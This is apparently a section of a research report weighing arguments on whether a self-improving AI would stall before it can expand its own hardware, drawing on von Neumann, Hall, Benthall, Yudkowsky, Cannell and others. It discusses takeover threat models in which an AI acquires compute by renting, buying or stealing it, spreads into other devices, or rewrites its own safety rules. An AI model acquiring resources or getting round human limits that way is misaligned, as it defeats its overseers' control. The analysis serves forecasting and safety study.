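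A chimpanzee's mind has a low ceiling, but it is hard to say whether extra hardware would raise it. Hall's comparison of modern humans with Neanderthals suggests that brain size alone did not set their ceilings. Neanderthal brains were about 10% larger than ours, yet on the evidence Hall had, their technology barely changed for 100,000 years. If the important difference lay in how the two brains worked, an AI in the chimpanzee's position would need a better design more than a bigger computer.

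The other argument is about inductive bias, the built-in assumptions that lead a learner to prefer some explanations of its experience over others. Strong assumptions speed up learning when they are right, but they limit the subjects a learner can handle and make it more likely to get stuck on a solution that is only better than similar ones. A learner with weak assumptions can in principle learn anything, but it is too slow for sizeable problems. The sceptic concludes that every usable learning system is limited in scope. Each system would then have a ceiling that depends on how well its assumptions fit the problem. A system whose assumptions suited chip design could have a low ceiling in general and still be above the hardware threshold.

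### Von Neumann's complexity barrier

In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann noticed that machines make things simpler than themselves, whereas living things have offspring as complex as they are and, through evolution, have produced more complex ones. He concluded that there is a critical level of complexity below which machines can make only simpler machines, so the process degenerates. Above that level, a properly arranged machine can make others more complex than itself, and the process can become "explosive".

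Von Neumann designed a machine above this barrier. It has a constructor that can build any machine from a coded description, a copier that duplicates descriptions, and a controller. The controller has the copier make a second copy of the machine's own description, then has the constructor build a new machine from one copy and attaches the other copy to it. The machine uses its description both as instructions to follow and as text to copy, so it doesn't need to contain a complete smaller model of itself. Any change to the description passes to the machine's descendants, so they can be more capable than the original.

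Every self-improving program has stalled, and sceptics can use the barrier to explain this by saying that all of them were too simple. But the barrier also implies that a sufficiently complex program would not stall, and Hall uses von Neumann's work to make this more hopeful case. Every living cell reproduces itself although no factory can, so the failure of all existing machines to do something does not prove it impossible. Hall makes a similar point about evolution. It also works by searching and building on what it finds, so it should have stalled at single-celled life, as AM did at half-page definitions. Since it kept going, there must be some way to keep the search manageable as complexity grows, and programmers might be able to copy it.

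Von Neumann's complexity barrier is separate from a hardware threshold. He imagined his machines floating in a large container with a practically unlimited supply of parts, which they could pick up whenever they needed them, so they didn't need the intelligence to invent parts or the money to buy them. A real system could be well above the complexity barrier and still stall because it had no way to get more chips.

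### Hall's reply from the scientific community

Hall thinks the sceptics are wrong, mainly because the scientific community has no obvious limit on what it can learn, even though individual scientists have limited memories, grow old, and may become too attached to one way of thinking. When the community's prevailing ideas fail, somebody eventually proposes better ones, as Alfred Wegener did with continental drift. This also answers the argument from inductive bias, because the community's members hold many different assumptions, some of which will fit the problem. Hall argues that if engineers can build a machine with human-level intelligence, they can build one that emulates the whole scientific community, and that machine would be universal.

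Hall's reply is mostly persuasive as an argument against a permanent ceiling. But a community searches well because its members differ, and a thousand copies of one program would start with the same assumptions. They might all get stuck in the same place unless something made them diverge.

The reply is weaker when hardware is fixed, because a community needs far more computing power than an individual. In 2007 Hall estimated that only the top ten or so supercomputers could run a human-level AI, and that one of them working full time would approximate a single ordinary person. He also thought that self-improvement would become unlimited only when AIs reached the level of research scientists and formed a community. A system confined to one such supercomputer would therefore have stalled without many more machines or an enormous gain in efficiency. Hall himself concluded only that any takeoff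 would be slower than people feared.

Progress in AI has weakened this part of the case. Hall predicted that early human-level AIs would be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers", because automatic programming was then among the least developed branches of AI. Programming is now one of the things AI does best, and companies run thousands of copies of a model at once.

### Benthall's argument from recalcitrance

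Sebastian Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, comes closer to the question of hardware. His target is the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) describes the growth of intelligence with the equation

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{O}{R}$$

In Bostrom's model, the rate at which a system's intelligence $I$ increases equals optimization power $O$, the effort put into improving the system, divided by recalcitrance $R$, the system's resistance to improvement. Bostrom expected a system to put some of its own intelligence into improving itself, so that $O$ would rise with $I$. If $O$ is proportional to $I$ and $R$ stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially.

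Benthall points out that recalcitrance might also rise with intelligence because, as Hanson argues, the easy improvements come first. If $O$ and $R$ both rise in proportion to intelligence, their ratio stays constant, so intelligence grows by the same amount each year.

Suppose a system starts at 100 on an invented intelligence scale and initially gains 10 points a year. If recalcitrance stays constant, the system reaches about 272 after ten years and 739 after twenty. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, it reaches 200 after ten years and 300 after twenty. If the threshold for expanding its hardware is 250, the system passes it after about nine years in the first case and fifteen in the second, so recalcitrance that rises in this way delays hardware expansion but does not prevent it.

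To get a stall, recalcitrance has to become infinite at some finite level of intelligence, and Benthall argues that for software improvement it does. He concentrates on prediction, since a system that improves its intelligence in any field must, among other things, get better at predicting what happens there. He models a predictor with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence:

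$$P(H \mid D) = \frac{P(D \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(D)}$$

Here $P(H)$ is the prior, the probability that the system assigns to a hypothesis $H$ before it receives the data $D$. The left side is the revised probability after it receives the data. A system that works like this can improve its predictions in only four ways.

| Route to better predictions | Limit | Can new software alone achieve it? |
|---|---|---|
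| Calculate more accurately | A perfect calculation | Yes, up to the limit |
| Calculate faster | The top speed of the hardware | Yes, up to the limit |
| Start with a better prior | The true prior | No |
| Get better data | None | No, the data must come from the world |

A system can improve its algorithms only until they calculate perfectly and make full use of its hardware. It cannot improve its prior intelligently, because the prior is by definition whatever the system believes before it learns anything. After that, it needs faster hardware or better data, both of which lie outside it. How hard they are to get depends on the system's surroundings as well as its intelligence. If they keep getting harder to find, growth will be too slow for an intelligence explosion.

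Benthall concludes that if hardware and data limit intelligence, the people who regulate general-purpose computers and data storage may matter more to the future of AI than the people who design algorithms. He also expects many systems to compete for these resources, with none of them in control.

The argument gives good reason to believe that there is a limit to software gains, but Benthall does not estimate how large those gains could be. As Yudkowsky noted, that depends on how inefficient the original program was. The limits on priors and data are also less strict in practice. A program gets its starting assumptions from its makers and can replace them after seeing that they work badly, although in Benthall's scheme this counts as learning from data. In some fields a system can produce its own data, for example by playing chess against itself.

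Benthall says that a system at its ceiling would have to try to obtain more hardware, and that its success would depend on its environment. If it could earn money and rent computers, it would not stall. His advice to regulators makes most sense on this reading, since rules about who may buy or use computers would raise the hardware threshold, perhaps above the ceiling. He says his is "not a decisive argument" against an intelligence explosion.

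### Limits from computational complexity

Yampolskiy's *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI* lists many limits on software that follow from mathematics and apply to any program. Some problems have no solution that any program can find. Others, such as the game of checkers, already have a perfect solution, so more intelligence cannot improve on it. The problems most relevant to a stall are those with no known fast method that always works, such as finding the shortest route through a set of cities. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists. In Yampolskiy's view, if they are right, programs will only ever solve these problems approximately, and better solutions will have to come from "additional hardware resources not higher intelligence".

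Limits of this kind concern the worst case, so they do not show that self-improvement would stall on fixed hardware. They imply that any fast method must fail on some sets of cities, but those sets may never come up in practice. Real problems usually have some structure that a program can exploit, and existing programs find provably shortest routes through thousands of real cities. More hardware would also do little for a system stuck on a worst-case problem. If each extra city doubled the work, a thousand times the computing power would allow for only ten more cities.

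Other limits on the list concern whether a system can recognise an improvement. Rice's theorem implies that no program can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether it has a particular behaviour, such as being good at chess. Löb's theorem implies that a consistent formal system cannot prove that everything it proves is true, so a machine that insisted on a proof of its successor's reliability might never get one. But Rice's theorem is about arbitrary programs, and a designer needs to judge only the ones it has written. It can also test them instead of demanding a proof, as human programmers do. Small errors that the tests miss might still build up over many generations until the system breaks down.

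Yampolskiy also reports a proof by the programmer Matt Mahoney that a self-improving program gains very little information. Suppose a program writes its successor without outside help, the successor does the same, and so on. Anyone could specify the $n$th program by giving the first program and the number $n$. Writing down $n$ takes only about $\log_2 n$ binary digits, so after a million generations the program contains at most about twenty binary digits of new information. This limit is real, but information of this kind is a poor measure of ability because it leaves out speed, and most of the value of improving software lies in getting answers sooner. For example, a program that plays perfect chess by examining every possible game is very short, but it would never finish in practice.

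The same confusion undermines a short proof of Yampolskiy's own. The proof starts with a program that cannot solve a problem, but rewrites itself and then solves it. Because the original program carried out the rewriting, it could solve the problem all along, which is a contradiction. This counts anything a program could eventually do as within its ability, however long it takes. If a program needed a thousand years to solve a problem and rewrote itself to solve it in an hour, it would have improved in the sense that matters for obtaining hardware.

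A system may also be too complex to understand itself, just as a squirrel cannot understand its own brain. If a system improves itself, its complexity might grow faster than its intelligence. Yampolskiy calls this the Munchausen obstacle, after the baron who claimed to have pulled himself out of a swamp by his own hair. It would limit how far the system could improve, possibly to a low level. But nobody has shown that systems become harder to understand fast enough for this to happen, and human programmers regularly improve systems that no single person fully understands.

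Yampolskiy writes that we are probably very far from these limits, and that a system that reached them would still look superintelligent to us. If so, the limits are well above the level of intelligence a system would plausibly need to expand its own hardware.

### Alexander's proof about machines that design machines

Samuel Alexander's *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (2019) proves that, under certain assumptions, no machine can design one more intelligent than itself. The proof depends on an unusual measure of intelligence based on the ordinal numbers, which continue the counting numbers past infinity. The first infinite ordinal, $\omega$, comes after 0, 1, 2 and so on, and is followed by $\omega + 1$, $\omega + 2$, and eventually $\omega \cdot 2$, $\omega^2$ and far larger ones. A computer program can stand for an ordinal by printing programs that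 stand for smaller ones. A program that prints nothing stands for 0, a program that prints that program stands for 1, and a program that forever prints programs for all the finite ordinals stands for $\omega$. Alexander suggests that reaching larger ordinals takes pattern-matching, creativity and the ability to generalise.

He imagines shutting an agent in an empty room for eternity, where it does nothing but state facts it knows. He defines its intelligence as the smallest ordinal greater than every ordinal for which it knows a program. Everything the agent knows is true, it knows all the logical consequences of what it knows, and some computer program could list all its knowledge.

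Suppose agent A designs agent B, knows B's code, and knows that B believes only truths. The proof then takes three steps.

1. Since A knows B's code, it can write a program that prints every program B knows to stand for an ordinal.
2. Since A knows that B is truthful, it knows that everything on this list really does stand for an ordinal. A's new program therefore stands for an ordinal too, one larger than any on the list.
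3. A thus knows an ordinal larger than any that B knows, so A is more intelligent than B.

It also follows that such a chain of designers must end, because each machine would have a smaller ordinal than its maker, and no sequence of ordinals can decrease forever. Alexander thinks this conclusion should interest even people who reject the measure of intelligence.

Alexander points out one gap in the argument against an intelligence explosion. Two machines could each write half the code of a third and keep their halves secret from each other. Neither would know the whole code, and the third machine might be more intelligent than both. A wider gap is that the proof does not apply to the developers of a neural network, who have its code but do not know that all its mathematical beliefs are true. Usually some are false.

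The result also leaves out time and computing power. An agent that takes a thousand years to reach a conclusion scores the same as one that reaches it in a second. A machine could therefore design a successor that was a million times faster at chip design and still score higher than that successor on Alexander's measure. The theorem shows that an idealised agent cannot design a successor that scores higher than itself on this one measure. It implies nothing about a hardware threshold, and adding hardware would not raise the limit, because the limit does not depend on computing power.

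### The introspection threshold

*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, July 2026) proposes a version of von Neumann's barrier for large language models. The researchers note that many attempts at self-improvement soon level off. Models that criticise and revise their own answers stop gaining after a few rounds, and without outside feedback they sometimes make their answers worse. Much of this evidence comes from models of 2023 and 2024, which are far weaker than current ones. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that a system can keep improving itself only if it can introspect, meaning that it can simulate its own program and use the results to change it. They conjecture that below this threshold, improvement is partial, dependent on outside help or liable to degenerate.

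They describe a self-improving program with the equation

$$e' = M(V(f_T(e)))$$

where $e$ is the program's current code and $e'$ is its next version. The function $f_T$ simulates the code for at most $T$ steps, $V$ evaluates what happened, and $M$ modifies the code accordingly. It might seem that no program could contain a full description of itself, but a standard theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene guarantees that such programs exist. They work much like von Neumann's machine, by storing a compact description and expanding it when necessary.

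Zhang and colleagues prove three main results about these programs. An introspective program can turn itself into any other program through a finite series of modifications. Conversely, a system that can make any chosen change to its own code must have this introspective structure, if it computes every change itself and nobody gives it a copy of its code. By Rice's theorem, no introspective program can always determine whether a change is an improvement. Limiting each simulation to $T$ steps avoids this problem, but the program's self-evaluation then covers only what it does in those steps.

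The first result is weaker than it sounds, because Zhang and colleagues prove it by having the program try every string of code in order of length until it finds the right one. Finding a string of only a thousand binary digits this way could take about $10^{301}$ steps, so the program can reach the target in principle but not in practice. Zhang and colleagues say that their theorems do not guarantee better performance from one version to the next.

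The second result depends on a condition that developers can easily remove. A language model cannot normally read the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, and Zhang and colleagues find no evidence that current models have complete introspection. But an engineer could give a model access to the files that contain those numbers and to the code that trained it. Zhang and colleagues reply that such a system would not be fully autonomous. That may be true, but the system could still keep improving, and the question of a stall depends only on whether it then needs people to supply hardware.

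Even if the conjecture is true, the introspection threshold is different from the hardware threshold. More computers would not give a system below the introspection threshold access to itself, and a system above it might still be able to improve only a little through software on its existing machines. Zhang and colleagues argue that because an introspective program can rewrite any part of its own code, including its safety rules, a dependable restriction has to be outside the program, in hardware or in human institutions. Benthall similarly advises regulating computers, but a system that stops improving because people refuse it more hardware may already be intelligent enough to use or even design that hardware.

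## The view that software gains carry a system past the threshold

Yudkowsky agrees with the sceptics that a system could improve its own code only up to a limit. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, he argues that the system would be able to get far better hardware long before it reached that limit. On this view, the best software that existing computers could run would be far more intelligent than people. A system that reached the human level could therefore still improve its software a great deal, and would need only part of that improvement to expand its hardware.

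### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

Yudkowsky treats self-improvement as an investment. A system uses thought to improve itself, and the improvement produces more or better thought, which it can use to improve itself again. He borrows the number $k$ from nuclear physics, where it is the average number of new neutrons each neutron in a pile of uranium produces. If $k$ is below one, the reaction dies out. The equivalent for AI is an "intelligence fizzle", which would happen if, for example, performance rose only with the logarithm of effort. If $k$ is slightly above one, intelligence grows steadily, as the world economy does, and Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to Hanson. If $k$ is well above one, the result is an intelligence explosion.

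How quickly the returns arrive matters as much as their size. In the first self-sustaining nuclear pile, built in Chicago in 1942, each fission caused an average of 1.0006 more ($k$ = 1.0006), and the reaction doubled every two minutes. It was that slow because it depended on the roughly 0.6% of neutrons that emerged late. If the prompt neutrons, which are released immediately, had given the same $k$ by themselves, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. In a self-improving system, new chip factories are like the late neutrons because their returns take time to arrive, and changes to code are like the prompt ones. Yudkowsky thinks the gains from code changes would be enough to sustain the process.

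This comes close to denying that the system would stall. Yudkowsky counts renting, buying or stealing time on existing computers among the quick gains, whereas this report counts them as hardware expansions. Part of his case therefore assumes that the system has already crossed the hardware threshold by the easiest route.

He also argues that a rational system would improve its code before it built chip factories. An investment that grows by a factor of 1.001 every hour grows by a factor of about 6,300 over a year, so it is far better than one that grows by a factor of 100 in the same time. This is a reason to expect software improvements first, but it doesn't establish how large the total gain would be. If the hourly gains stopped after a week, they would have added only about 18%.

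The system Yudkowsky imagines improves itself until it can predict the structure of proteins. It then emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make proteins to order, and uses the products to build molecular nanotechnology and much faster computers. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold, a program with no general intelligence, largely solved protein structure prediction, but this did not lead to molecular nanotechnology. Predicting protein structures was evidently not enough by itself to cross the threshold he had in mind.

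### Evidence from human evolution

Yudkowsky's main evidence for large returns is the fossil record. By his figures, the step from the ape-like *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* took 3.2 million years, and the step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans took only 1.8 million. If each improvement to the brain had been much harder than the last, the second step should have taken much longer than the first.

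Yudkowsky suggests that the second step may have been smaller, or that natural selection may have favoured intelligence more strongly by then. He has no measure of ancient intelligence and admits that he is arguing loosely from brain sizes, throat shapes, tools and campfires. He thinks this evidence suggests steady or slightly accelerating progress.

He has a better argument from the mathematics of evolution. A mutation that raises its bearer's reproductive success by a small fraction $s$ has a chance of about $2s$ of spreading through a population of $N$ individuals, and takes about

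$$\frac{2\ln N}{s}$$

generations to do so. In a population of 500,000, a mutation with a 3% advantage has a 6% chance of spreading and takes about 875 generations. If the advantage were a hundred times smaller, the chance would be 0.06% and the time 87,500 generations, or nearly two million years. The benefit of each improvement cannot have shrunk that much, or human evolution would have almost stopped. However, the formula measures reproductive success and not intelligence. If people preferred clever mates, a tiny gain in intelligence could have brought a large gain in offspring, and Yudkowsky accepts that this may have happened to some extent.

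Brain size is more direct evidence about hardware. Human brains are about four times as large as those of chimpanzees, but Yudkowsky thinks that most of the difference in ability came from better algorithms. Evolution can enlarge an organ quickly, so if a larger brain had been enough, human intelligence would probably have evolved much faster. He concludes that large gains in intelligence do not always require exponentially more hardware. The comparison is good evidence against a low ceiling caused by such a requirement, but it comes from a single lineage, whose brains still quadrupled in size.

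The brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy. If extra thinking had been of little use, brains would have shrunk to save energy as they became more efficient. They grew instead, which suggests that better algorithms made additional brain tissue more valuable. Yudkowsky thinks extra hardware also makes better algorithms more valuable, so adding computers alone might turn a fizzle into an explosion. If so, a system could fizzle on its original hardware for exactly the reason proposed in the argument for a stall.

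Yudkowsky applies the fossil evidence to AI by supposing that a self-improving system faces the same curve of difficulty as natural selection did. Natural selection applied roughly constant pressure, but a self-improving system applies more as it improves. If constant pressure produced steady gains, increasing pressure should produce accelerating ones. He adds that engineers should find the curve easier than evolution did because they can plan ahead. For example, evolution has hardly ever produced a freely rotating wheel, since half a wheel is useless, but people build them easily.

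This step is an analogy. The fossils record a blind process that tested living animals in the real world for millions of years, so they do not show what a program can achieve by rewriting itself in a data centre. Yudkowsky cites an estimate that evolution tried between $10^{30}$ and $10^{40}$ organisms before it produced people. A system on a fixed compute budget could not search that widely, so it would have to search far more cleverly.

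The gap between people and chimpanzees may also come largely from one-time changes such as language, which let people accumulate knowledge over generations. If so, better algorithms contributed less to the gap than they seem to have, and a system that learns from human writing already has the benefit of language. Yudkowsky replies that a species as young as ours is unlikely to have crossed every important threshold. People cannot, for example, copy a skill from one brain to another or rewrite their own code. This is a reasonable guess, but historical growth rates can hardly confirm it, as he admits.

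### The minimum needed to start

Good's argument began with a machine that surpasses people at everything. Yudkowsky thinks an intelligence explosion would need much less. Natural selection cannot write a computer program, yet it designed the human mind, so even a very stupid process can design a mind with enough search. An AI whose changes are worse than a human programmer's might make up for it by trying many more of them, and it might need far fewer designs than evolution because it chooses them better. It would also use each improvement to search for the next.

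For an upper limit on the threshold, he imagines an AI as able as John von Neumann that runs faster than a person and has many copies. If this AI could not build something better than itself, people could not either. He guesses that an explosion would start somewhere between this level and that of an improved optimizing compiler, but says the estimate mostly reflects his ignorance.

He also considers the possibility that partial competence is nearly useless. Mice would probably do no better than chance at improving mice. Likewise, a system might contribute almost nothing until it could do computer science as well as people, and people would have to make all the improvements until then. AI systems now write a great deal of useful software, so the field has passed the stage at which such a stall seemed most likely. But expanding hardware has different requirements from starting an explosion,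 so a system could start one and still level off before it could expand its hardware.

### What the human brain proves

A human brain runs on roughly ten watts and fits inside a skull, so human-level intelligence is physically possible on modest hardware. Steven Byrnes (2025) goes further in *Foom & Doom 1*, arguing that most of human intelligence comes from a fairly simple learning algorithm in the cortex, the brain's outer layer. Nobody yet understands this algorithm, but Byrnes thinks an AI that used one like it could reach human level at human speed on something like one gaming graphics chip (GPU), and could even be trained there. He expects the step from the first impressive version to superintelligence to take no more than about thirty person-years of research.

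If Byrnes is right, the hardware overhang is already enormous, because a data centre has far more computing power than a system would need to become superintelligent. But his scenario gives little support to the idea of gradual self-improvement. He thinks Yudkowsky overemphasized AI doing AI research, because an AI good at that would already be good at everything else.

Byrnes also doubts that large language models will ever reach superintelligence or find the missing algorithm without much human help. In 2025 he used the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem posed in 1859, to explain why a simple idea might remain undiscovered for so long. He argued that its proof might turn out to be elegant, even though a million-dollar prize had not yet produced one. If existing systems did find the missing algorithm, that would be a software improvement of the kind at issue.

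The brain proves less about any particular set of chips. Biological hardware stores and moves information in ways that GPUs do not, and converting its abilities into computer operations takes a lot of guesswork. *New report on how much computational power it takes to match the human brain* uses four methods and warns that all of them are limited by severe gaps in our understanding of how the brain processes information. The brain is also evidence only that a good design exists, and a self-improving program might not find it. Finally, the brain demonstrates only human-level intelligence. One person can rent a server but cannot design and manufacture an advanced chip alone, so whether human-level intelligence is above the hardware threshold depends on how the system would get more hardware.

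Yudkowsky argues that a system would not need to match all of humanity's brainpower to outdo human research. Counting every synapse of seven billion people gives about $10^{26}$ operations a second. But few people are scientists, and those few spend years in school, sleep for part of each day, and explain their ideas to one another slowly in words. Brains also use their computing power badly on tasks for which they did not evolve. For example, the chess program Deep Rybka 3 was far stronger than the world champion Garry Kasparov while running on only 2.8 billion operations a second. Yudkowsky suspects that a moderately well-funded project could buy as much effective computing power as human civilisation devotes to the relevant research. The chess result is solid evidence about chess, but how far it extends to research is a guess.

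### Cannell's objection about hardware

The engineer Jacob Cannell thinks Yudkowsky greatly overestimates the room for improvement. In *Brain Efficiency*, Cannell argues that if the brain is already close to practical physical limits, an AI that merely matches it will have used up most of that room, leaving little for a sudden takeoff. He extended the argument in two posts in 2023, and the dispute that followed treated two separate questions as one: how many operations a machine can get from each unit of energy, and how much intelligence a program can get from each operation.

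The hardware dispute began with Yudkowsky's claim that the brain uses about half a million times as much energy as thermodynamics requires. In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* (2023), Cannell estimates that the brain performs about $10^{14}$ synaptic operations a second on ten watts, or roughly 600,000 electronvolts per operation. A machine a million times as efficient would have only about one electronvolt for each operation, which he thinks is too little for any conventional computer to work reliably.

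DaemonicSigil replied in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023) that the laws of physics are much less strict, requiring a computer at room temperature to use only about 0.02 electronvolts to erase a bit, even when the erasure must be very reliable. On that basis, multiplying two eight-bit numbers need take no more than 0.32 electronvolts, whereas Cannell had estimated about 6,000 for an equivalent operation in the brain's analog style. Moving a bit has no minimum energy requirement, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data without using any energy. Cannell answered that he had meant conventional computers, which waste the energy stored in every bit they erase, and agreed that he should say so more carefully.

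Experts have also differed on how energy-efficient the brain is. The physicist Jess Riedel, in Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel Spring 2020* (2020), thought it very unlikely that the brain is anywhere near the thermodynamic limit. David Wolpert, in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert January 23 2020* (2020), presumed that evolution had made the brain highly efficient because it uses so much energy. He was also sceptical of computers that avoid using energy to erase bits. The two views are compatible, because the brain could be close to the best that conventional engineering allows and still be very far from the thermodynamic limit.

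This disagreement hardly matters to whether a system stalls on fixed hardware, because rewriting a program does not change how much energy a chip uses for each operation, as a commenter told Cannell. Energy limits become important at the next stage, when they restrict how much better a chip the system could design. They do not restrict how many chips it could use. Another commenter, habryka, replied to Cannell's 2023 post *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* that a superintelligence could just build a brain the size of a factory. Unlike a human brain, which has to fit inside a skull, a data centre can draw as much power as its owners will pay for.

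### Cannell's objection about software

Cannell's argument about software could lower the limit on how far software gains can carry a system. Brains have evolved over hundreds of millions of years, and distant branches of the animal kingdom arrived at similar solutions. AI researchers then found much the same solution in neural networks. Cannell concludes that a dramatically better method is unlikely to exist, and that intelligence depends mostly on the amount of computation used in training. He compares AI to video games, where programmers quickly learn to get nearly everything out of each new machine, but none could get a modern game engine to run on a 1970s Atari.

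If the comparison holds, a system would soon reach its software ceiling and need more chips, although Cannell expects fairly smooth progress rather than a stall. But he concedes that this argument is "softer and less quantitative" than the one about hardware. Evolution's repeated solutions show that neural networks are a good way to build a brain out of cells, but they are weaker evidence about the best program for a GPU. Cannell also accepts that small, fast networks are better than brains at Go, which he attributes to the game's simplicity. Chip design and programming are much more complex, but a specialised system may still have plenty of room to outperform a general-purpose brain at them.

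One reader of *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* objected that its argument proves too much, because it seems to imply that humans could not have pulled so far ahead of chimpanzees. Cannell attributes that lead to human brains receiving about ten times as much effective training, enough for language to emerge. Another reader expected software alone to bring a ten- to thousandfold improvement before the process got "blocked by needing slow expensive hardware changes". Progress might then stall, but a hundredfold gain, the middle of that range, might be more than enough to cross the threshold first.

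Cannell also argues that self-improvement takes time because each new version needs training. He estimates that training a human-level system takes between $10^{24}$ and $10^{26}$ operations, and assumes that each further level takes ten times as many as the one before. Suppose the human-level system took $10^{25}$ operations and has 10,000 high-end 2023 GPUs, each performing $10^{15}$ operations a second. At full speed, the next level would take about four months to train, the one after that more than three years, and the one after that about thirty-two years. On those assumptions, the system could keep improving, but so slowly that it would have stalled for practical purposes.

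The delay disappears if the software improves fast enough. If each level made training ten times as efficient, every new level would take the same four months. The example therefore depends on how quickly efficiency improves, which is the point in dispute. The computation required for training can cause a stall if software progress is weak, but it does not show that this will be the case.

### More copies, faster copies or smarter ones

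Even if Cannell is right about both kinds of efficiency, a large data centre could run many minds. He puts a brain's memory at about ten terabytes and its speed at the equivalent of $10^{16}$ operations a second. By his figures, 100,000 high-end GPUs of 2023 would have enough memory for about a thousand brains and enough raw speed for ten thousand. A system no more intelligent than a person might therefore have the labour of a large research institute.

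More efficient software increases that labour. After a hundredfold gain in efficiency, the same hardware could run a hundred times as many copies, run each copy faster, or support a larger and more intelligent model. Ord regards models of a labour explosion as something like a lower bound, because a system would presumably use its research to increase its intelligence as well as its labour. However, extra labour makes a stall less likely only if it helps the system cross the hardware threshold.

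Extra copies help most when there is a way to check their answers. Suppose one copy has a 0.1% chance of solving a chip design problem, and a simulator can recognise a correct solution. A thousand independent copies would then have a 63% chance of finding one, and five thousand would have more than a 99% chance. Long projects can benefit even more. One copy with an even chance of completing each step of a twenty-step project would finish the project about once in a million attempts. With ten copies working on every step and a reliable check after each, the chance rises to 98%.

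Without a check, the copies have to judge each other's work. A majority vote among 101 independent copies will be right about 98% of the time if each copy is right 60% of the time, but only about 2% of the time if each is right 40% of the time, which is worse than a single copy would do alone. In discussing efficiency, Ord similarly notes that much recent progress has come from training models on tasks with answers that a computer can verify, and that even unlimited computing power might not produce good performance on other tasks.

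These calculations also assume that the copies make independent mistakes, but copies of one model tend to fail on the same problems, as do the equally able physicists in Yudkowsky's 1998 thought experiment. Giving the copies different information, methods or training would help, and would make them more like Hall's machine version of the scientific community. However, adding copies will not solve a problem that requires an idea none of them can understand.

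Yudkowsky's favourite evidence on how much numbers help is a 1999 internet chess game between Kasparov and "The World", a team of more than fifty thousand people, about five thousand of whom voted on a typical move. Kasparov won after four months, though Yudkowsky judged that the team played far better than its best members could have alone. Yudkowsky later said the evidence was substantially weaker because he had learned that Kasparov was reading the team's online discussions during the game. The team also chose its moves by a vote among people of mixed ability, who could not copy each other's skills as AI systems can.

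He thinks science has the same problem, because the number of scientists has grown enormously since 1970 while real progress has not sped up to match. This is his impression from outside most of the fields concerned, and harder problems would explain it as well as poor teamwork would. If poor teamwork is the cause, AI copies might avoid the slowdown by combining their efforts better than people do, but harder problems would hold back extra copies too.

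Faster copies avoid some of these difficulties. Many discoveries depend on earlier ones, so a crowd cannot divide up the work, but a faster thinker can get through the sequence sooner. Yudkowsky thinks an extra decade is worth much more to science than extra researchers. But faster thinking does not speed up a particle accelerator or a chip factory. He points out that most laboratories shut at night, which suggests that they are limited more by their researchers' time than by their equipment. Telescopes and accelerators, by contrast, run on tight schedules, so faster astronomers would just spend more time waiting for a turn. Making chips is probably more like astronomy in this respect, because an engineer who thinks a hundred times as fast still has to wait for the factory to produce a test chip.

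Many copies of a system can sometimes pass a threshold that one copy cannot, so the hardware threshold is not a single level of individual intelligence. Inventing a new kind of computer may depend on insights that no number of mediocre engineers would have. Improving an existing chip involves thousands of smaller problems, and simulators can check solutions to many of them, so a large workforce could make up for much of what each copy lacks in intelligence. Renting more computers mainly takes money, and a thousand copies doing ordinary paid work can earn far more than one, as long as there are enough customers and the system can spend what it earns.

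## The view that people and firms supply the hardware, so a stall is temporary

Companies already spend revenue from their AI systems on more computers, without needing a system to request them. People who stress this think the argument for a stall unrealistically assumes a program with a fixed set of machines and nobody to add more. Real systems belong to firms that order chips a year or more in advance for commercial reasons, so a system that ran out of software improvements would soon receive new hardware anyway and start improving again.

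### Where to draw the boundary

A model might reach its software ceiling at a company whose next data centre opens in eight months. If the self-improving system is the program, it has stalled until outsiders supply more hardware. If the system is the whole company, it has not stalled, because its employees are working on its next improvement. If the system is the whole economy, including the chipmakers, hardware expansion is an ordinary part of self-improvement and has been going on for decades.

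The plans of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, fit the company-wide boundary. In October 2026 it published a prospectus, the document a company must issue before it first sells shares to the public. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz interprets its core business plan as "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, and notes its claim that it will otherwise lose to its rivals. In this loop, customers pay for the models, and the company gets chips with their money and its investors' money, then uses the chips to train better models. The hardware threshold is then the level of ability at which a model earns enough, or seems likely to earn enough, to pay for more computers.

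Chipmakers have their own feedback loop, because engineers design new chips on computers that contain older ones. *Sustained Strong Recursion*, a LessWrong essay, treats this loop as weak. It argues that investors who could reinvest only their 1998 income each year would lose most of the benefit of compound interest, while engineers restricted to 1998 computers would lose much less. A commenter objected that modern chips are so complex that engineers have to simulate them before manufacture to catch errors, and that no 1998 computer could have simulated the most advanced research chips of a decade later. If the commenter is right, the chip industry would have stalled on fixed hardware. But the dependence may be looser, because engineers can probably design better chips on machines that are five or ten years old.

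Where to draw the system's boundary depends on the question. It makes sense to include the company and its suppliers when forecasting how capable AI will be in three years, because their purchases will affect the result. But the boundary has to exclude them if the question is whether people could hold the system back by refusing it chips.

### An exchange on LessWrong in 2012

In 2011 Alexander Kruel, who wrote online as XiXiDu, began emailing researchers questions about the risks of AI, according to the LessWrong Wiki's *Interview Series On Risks From AI*. He recalls in *Talk:Interview series on risks from AI* that he twice asked LessWrong readers to help refine the questions. Several readers argued about hardware in response to one of these requests, in early 2012.

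It began with a reader who expected rapid self-improvement to follow almost automatically once people understood AI. The reader thought a program would first recompile itself more efficiently, then divide its work among several processors, use undocumented chip instructions and move into neighbouring devices. Eventually it would alter its own chip, perhaps by manipulating the electrical currents inside it, because every computation is also a physical process.

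A sceptic answered that engineers design processors so that no sequence of instructions can change them permanently, so any feedback between software and hardware has to leave the chip, usually "through humans", who are slow and make mistakes. The sceptic expected people and machines together to improve steadily, without an explosion.

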